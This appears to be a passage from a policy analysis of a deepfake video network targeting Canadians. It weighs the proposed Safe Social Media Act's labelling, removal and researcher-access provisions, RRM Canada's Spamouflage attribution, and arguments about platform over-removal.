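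Realistic satire is harder to judge. Meta considered the fake video of the Scottish councillor satire, but she disagreed. Under the Act, a public official would have to make the same kind of judgement about a video of a candidate, possibly during a campaign, and the person who posted it could face a penalty.

### What the Safe Social Media Act would require

In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the Government of Canada argues that its second measure is needed because voluntary action by online services has not kept pace with the harms. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with the power to investigate companies, order them to comply and fine them. The bill would place duties on platforms rather than on the people who post, which is an advantage when nobody knows who posted the videos.

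The *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), as introduced on 10 June, would apply to social media services above a size set by cabinet regulation. The cabinet could also add smaller services that posed a significant risk. TikTok and Instagram would almost certainly be covered. The committee may have changed some of the wording since.

Companies would have to reduce the risk that users see "harmful content", which the bill limits to seven categories:

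- intimate content shared without consent
- content that sexually victimises children or revictimises survivors
- content that induces a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
- content that incites violence
- terrorism or violent extremism

A fabricated political opinion fits none of the bill's categories. The hatred category is the closest, since some of the videos set Canadians against Americans, but it requires detestation or vilification on a ground such as national origin. The bill specifies that disdain, dislike or an attempt to discredit someone is not enough, so an angry video about tariffs would rarely qualify.

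The duty to remove content is narrower still, covering only the sexual victimisation of children and intimate content shared without consent, including realistic AI-made nudes. If Raven's operator had made a sexual deepfake of Hetherington and a user had flagged it, Meta would normally have had 24 hours to either dismiss the flag as baseless or redundant or block the video in Canada. Raven's deepfake showed her talking about job losses, so Meta would have had no legal duty to take the reel down.

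A section on automated posting has the same limit. It would require companies to label harmful content that software had made more prominent by posting it repeatedly. Even if the network's operators had automated all their posting, their videos would get the label only if they fell into one of the seven categories.

### The labelling duty

One part of the bill does cover private people outside elections. It defines synthetic content as a depiction of a person, object, place or event, made with AI or other technical means, that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. Raven's reel fits that definition well. If such content met criteria that the government would set later, platforms would have to take adequate measures to label it, as far as is reasonable.

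The Commission would judge whether a platform's measures were adequate by how much synthetic content they caught, how often they mislabelled genuine videos and whether better detection was technically feasible. It would also consider the platform's size and resources. TikTok's 4% label rate on the videos built from real footage would count against it on the first criterion. TikTok could reasonably answer that redrawn lips are hard to detect and that a more aggressive system would mislabel many genuine videos.

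Platforms would also have to publish digital safety plans explaining how they labelled synthetic content and how well their measures worked. These plans could be more valuable than the labels themselves, because small labels had little effect in The Dais's study. The public currently has a figure for TikTok's performance on this network only because McGill researchers produced one.

The maximum penalty would be $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue in the previous financial year, whichever was greater. For Meta, the 3% would be greater, because its revenue is far above the roughly $333 million at which the two amounts are equal. The revenue of the whole corporate group counts, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate violation. However, a company could defend itself by showing it had exercised due diligence, and the stated purpose of penalties under the bill is compliance,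 not punishment.

None of this could have affected the network in time. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that most of the details would come in regulations the government had not yet proposed, and that the changes were probably several years away even if Parliament moved quickly. By then, lip-sync tools may be very different from the ones used on Hetherington.

### The fear that platforms would remove too much

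Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, titled his post on the bill "Everything All At Once", according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026). Besides the duties on harmful content, the bill includes rules for AI chatbots and a way to keep children under 16 off some social media. In a package this large, the two short sections on synthetic content could easily get little attention in committee.

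A more general objection is that laws like this one encourage companies to remove lawful speech. A company risks a large fine if it leaves up illegal content, but usually loses only a user if it removes lawful content. The 24-hour deadline adds to the pressure because the company would have to block flagged content before the poster could respond. Someone could exploit this by flagging an opponent's posts.

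The bill contains safeguards against that. A company could dismiss frivolous or bad-faith flags, and would have to reconsider a decision if the poster asked. It would not have to search its service for harmful content, though rules could require it to stop uploads of child sexual abuse material. The general duty on harmful content would not require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately" limited users' expression.

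That last safeguard limits what the law can require of a company, but it doesn't stop a cautious company from removing more. The narrow scope of the removal duty protects better against this, because a moderator can usually recognise a sexual image from the image alone.

If Parliament added political deepfakes to the removal duty, a moderator would have a day to work out whether Jikh had really said that Canada's economy was collapsing. Many moderators would probably remove such videos to be safe, including some genuine ones. The critics' argument would therefore be much stronger against a bill that dealt with this network than against the one the government introduced.

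A narrower rule, requiring platforms to act when the person shown complains and supplies the original footage, might avoid much of the problem. With Hetherington's June video, a platform would settle her case in minutes. The rule would not help people who never learn of the fake, but moderators would not have to judge political opinions.

### The unit that exposes foreign campaigns

Rapid Response Mechanism Canada (RRM Canada), the Global Affairs Canada unit, dates from the 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. Its mandate is to support Canada's efforts against foreign state-sponsored disinformation, according to the department's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025). It monitors online discussion, analyses publicly available data and sometimes names the state it holds responsible.

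Its notice on the second Spamouflage campaign is an example of this. The campaign targeted ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada. Its operators posted deepfakes of one of them, a commentator critical of China, in the replies to nearly 100 Canadian accounts on X, 65 of which belonged to the federal government.

RRM Canada attributed the campaign to China with high confidence. Its analysts worked from published research by Microsoft, Graphika and the security company Mandiant, and compared the new posts with earlier Spamouflage activity. They found the same tactics, repeated text and stray Chinese characters. They also found accounts left over from campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections.

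The reused accounts are the most persuasive of these clues because they connect the campaign to operations that others had already studied. The McGill researchers had no comparable evidence. Chinese-language settings and a rough time zone can suggest where an operator works, but not which earlier operation the same people ran. Government analysts using the same public data might not learn much more, although Canada's intelligence agencies could have information they would not publish.

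The two cases also differ greatly in reach. Spamouflage had produced more than 5,000 posts, and nearly all of those on X had between 0 and 30 impressions. RRM Canada judged the effect on the general public to be minimal. Videos in the network identified by McGill researchers averaged about 6,900 plays. Impressions and plays are different measures, but the gap is so large that more people almost certainly saw the videos.

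RRM Canada nevertheless had good reason to publish the Spamouflage notice. The operators had released people's home addresses and phone numbers and had posted sexually explicit deepfakes of one target. A foreign state's harassment of people in Canada is serious even if few others see it. But a mandate focused on foreign states leaves a gap for a network that reached far more people and had no known sponsor.

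Global Affairs Canada responded to Spamouflage by notifying the people targeted, raising its concerns with the Chinese embassy and contacting the platforms. The platforms removed some of the content, but new Spamouflage accounts kept appearing. In the McGill case, an embassy complaint would make sense only with evidence that a government was involved. Notifying targets and contacting platforms would not require knowing who was behind the accounts, and notification could be especially useful to creators who otherwise depend on followers to spot fakes of them.

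The department issued its statement on 6 March 2025, just over six months after the campaign began. On the same timetable, a notice about the McGill network would not appear until February 2027, so the lack of one by early December 2026 means little. Extra money could speed up the work, but it would not by itself extend the unit's mandate to an operator who was only testing software or looking for an audience.

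Academics can publish what they find without first deciding whether a state was responsible. But they cannot compel TikTok or Meta to answer questions, and neither company has to take their findings as seriously as a call from a foreign ministry.

### Mohit Rajhans on volume and business models

Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert whom Serapio interviewed, doubts that the federal measures can keep up. He argues that anyone, whether 15 or 55, can now make a deepfake and may do it "out of pure boredom". If so, a government that looks for foreign agents will overlook many of the people making deepfakes.

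The network's output supports part of his argument. The operators needed only another script to make the next video from their clip of Jikh, while anyone checking it had to find the original footage and compare the two. When a fake takes so much less work to make than to check, platforms will always be tempted to check very little.

Volume does not explain everything, though, since TikTok left the avatar accounts running even after labelling most of their videos. More moderators might have helped, but TikTok also needed to connect the information it had.

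Rajhans also blames the platforms' business model. He argues that the technology behind legitimate AI products also produces harmful content, and that companies are reluctant to restrict tools that make them money. TikTok's parent company owns several AI video tools, and platforms benefit when people keep watching. But we don't know whether the network's operators used any of those tools, so the case is consistent with his argument but not strong evidence for it. Platforms can also lose money if fakes drive away creators and advertisers.

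In the short term, he proposes that governments and companies share far more information and use surveillance technology to find people they can hold accountable. This would address the network's anonymity more directly than either Act. TikTok and Meta each see only their own part of a network that used both services, and Canadian authorities may have leads that neither company has.

It would also carry the greatest risk to ordinary users. Many people have good reasons to post about politics under a false name, including the Chinese-speaking critics whom Spamouflage harassed. A system that could identify Raven's operator could also identify them. A sensible version would limit sharing to accounts that a platform had already linked to a deceptive network, and would require a court order before anyone handed over names.

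### Access to platform data

Steel describes the network as the third of its kind that the Centre documented in 2026. In each case the researchers worked from publicly visible information, and they had to ask YouTube for the secession channels' creation and ownership records.

There is a strong argument for giving researchers TikTok's log-in, device and removal records. Companies have little reason to publicise networks they missed, and governments tend to concentrate on foreign states. Independent researchers can investigate networks that companies miss and those with no link to a foreign state, but without these records they cannot show who controlled the accounts or whether TikTok removed all of them. The public then has to rely on TikTok's own description of how well it did.

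The main objections concern privacy and security. Device records cover innocent users as well as suspects, and an account that looks suspicious may belong to a real person. Publishing details could also teach operators which mistakes to avoid. Accreditation, secure access and limits on what researchers may publish would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

The Safe Social Media Act takes roughly this approach. The Commission could accredit research and educational organisations, then order a platform to give their researchers data for a specific project. It could attach conditions on confidentiality, security and personal information. A platform could ask the Commission to cancel an order that caused undue hardship.

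However, researchers could request only data that a platform had used to prepare certain parts of its digital safety plan, and the inventory would exclude videos, captions and other user content. McGill could probably ask for records of how well TikTok's labelling system worked, because the plan must cover labelling. Its claim to log-in or device records would be weaker, since the plan doesn't have to cover coordinated political accounts. The bill might therefore help researchers explain the 4% but not identify who ran the network.

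### Where the explanations part

The Ontario minister and the federal government both believe the law requires too little of platforms. This view is more convincing for Meta than for TikTok, because Meta interpreted its own rule on manipulated images as not covering invented words. TikTok's published rules had long prohibited most of what the network's operators did. A law banning the same things would make a difference at TikTok only if the threat of a fine made the company enforce its rules better.

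Rajhans would expect the fine to achieve less, because he thinks the platforms lack the capacity to police so much content. TikTok's internal records could help show which view is right. If its systems flagged the accounts in September and nobody acted, the company gave the problem too little priority, which a penalty could change. If nothing flagged them until McGill published, better detection and information sharing would probably help more than a fine.

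Researchers outside TikTok cannot tell which happened. Access to TikTok's records would help settle the question, so it deserves more weight in the debate than a wider ban on deepfakes. As introduced, the Safe Social Media Act would give researchers access to those records only if TikTok had used them to write its safety plan.
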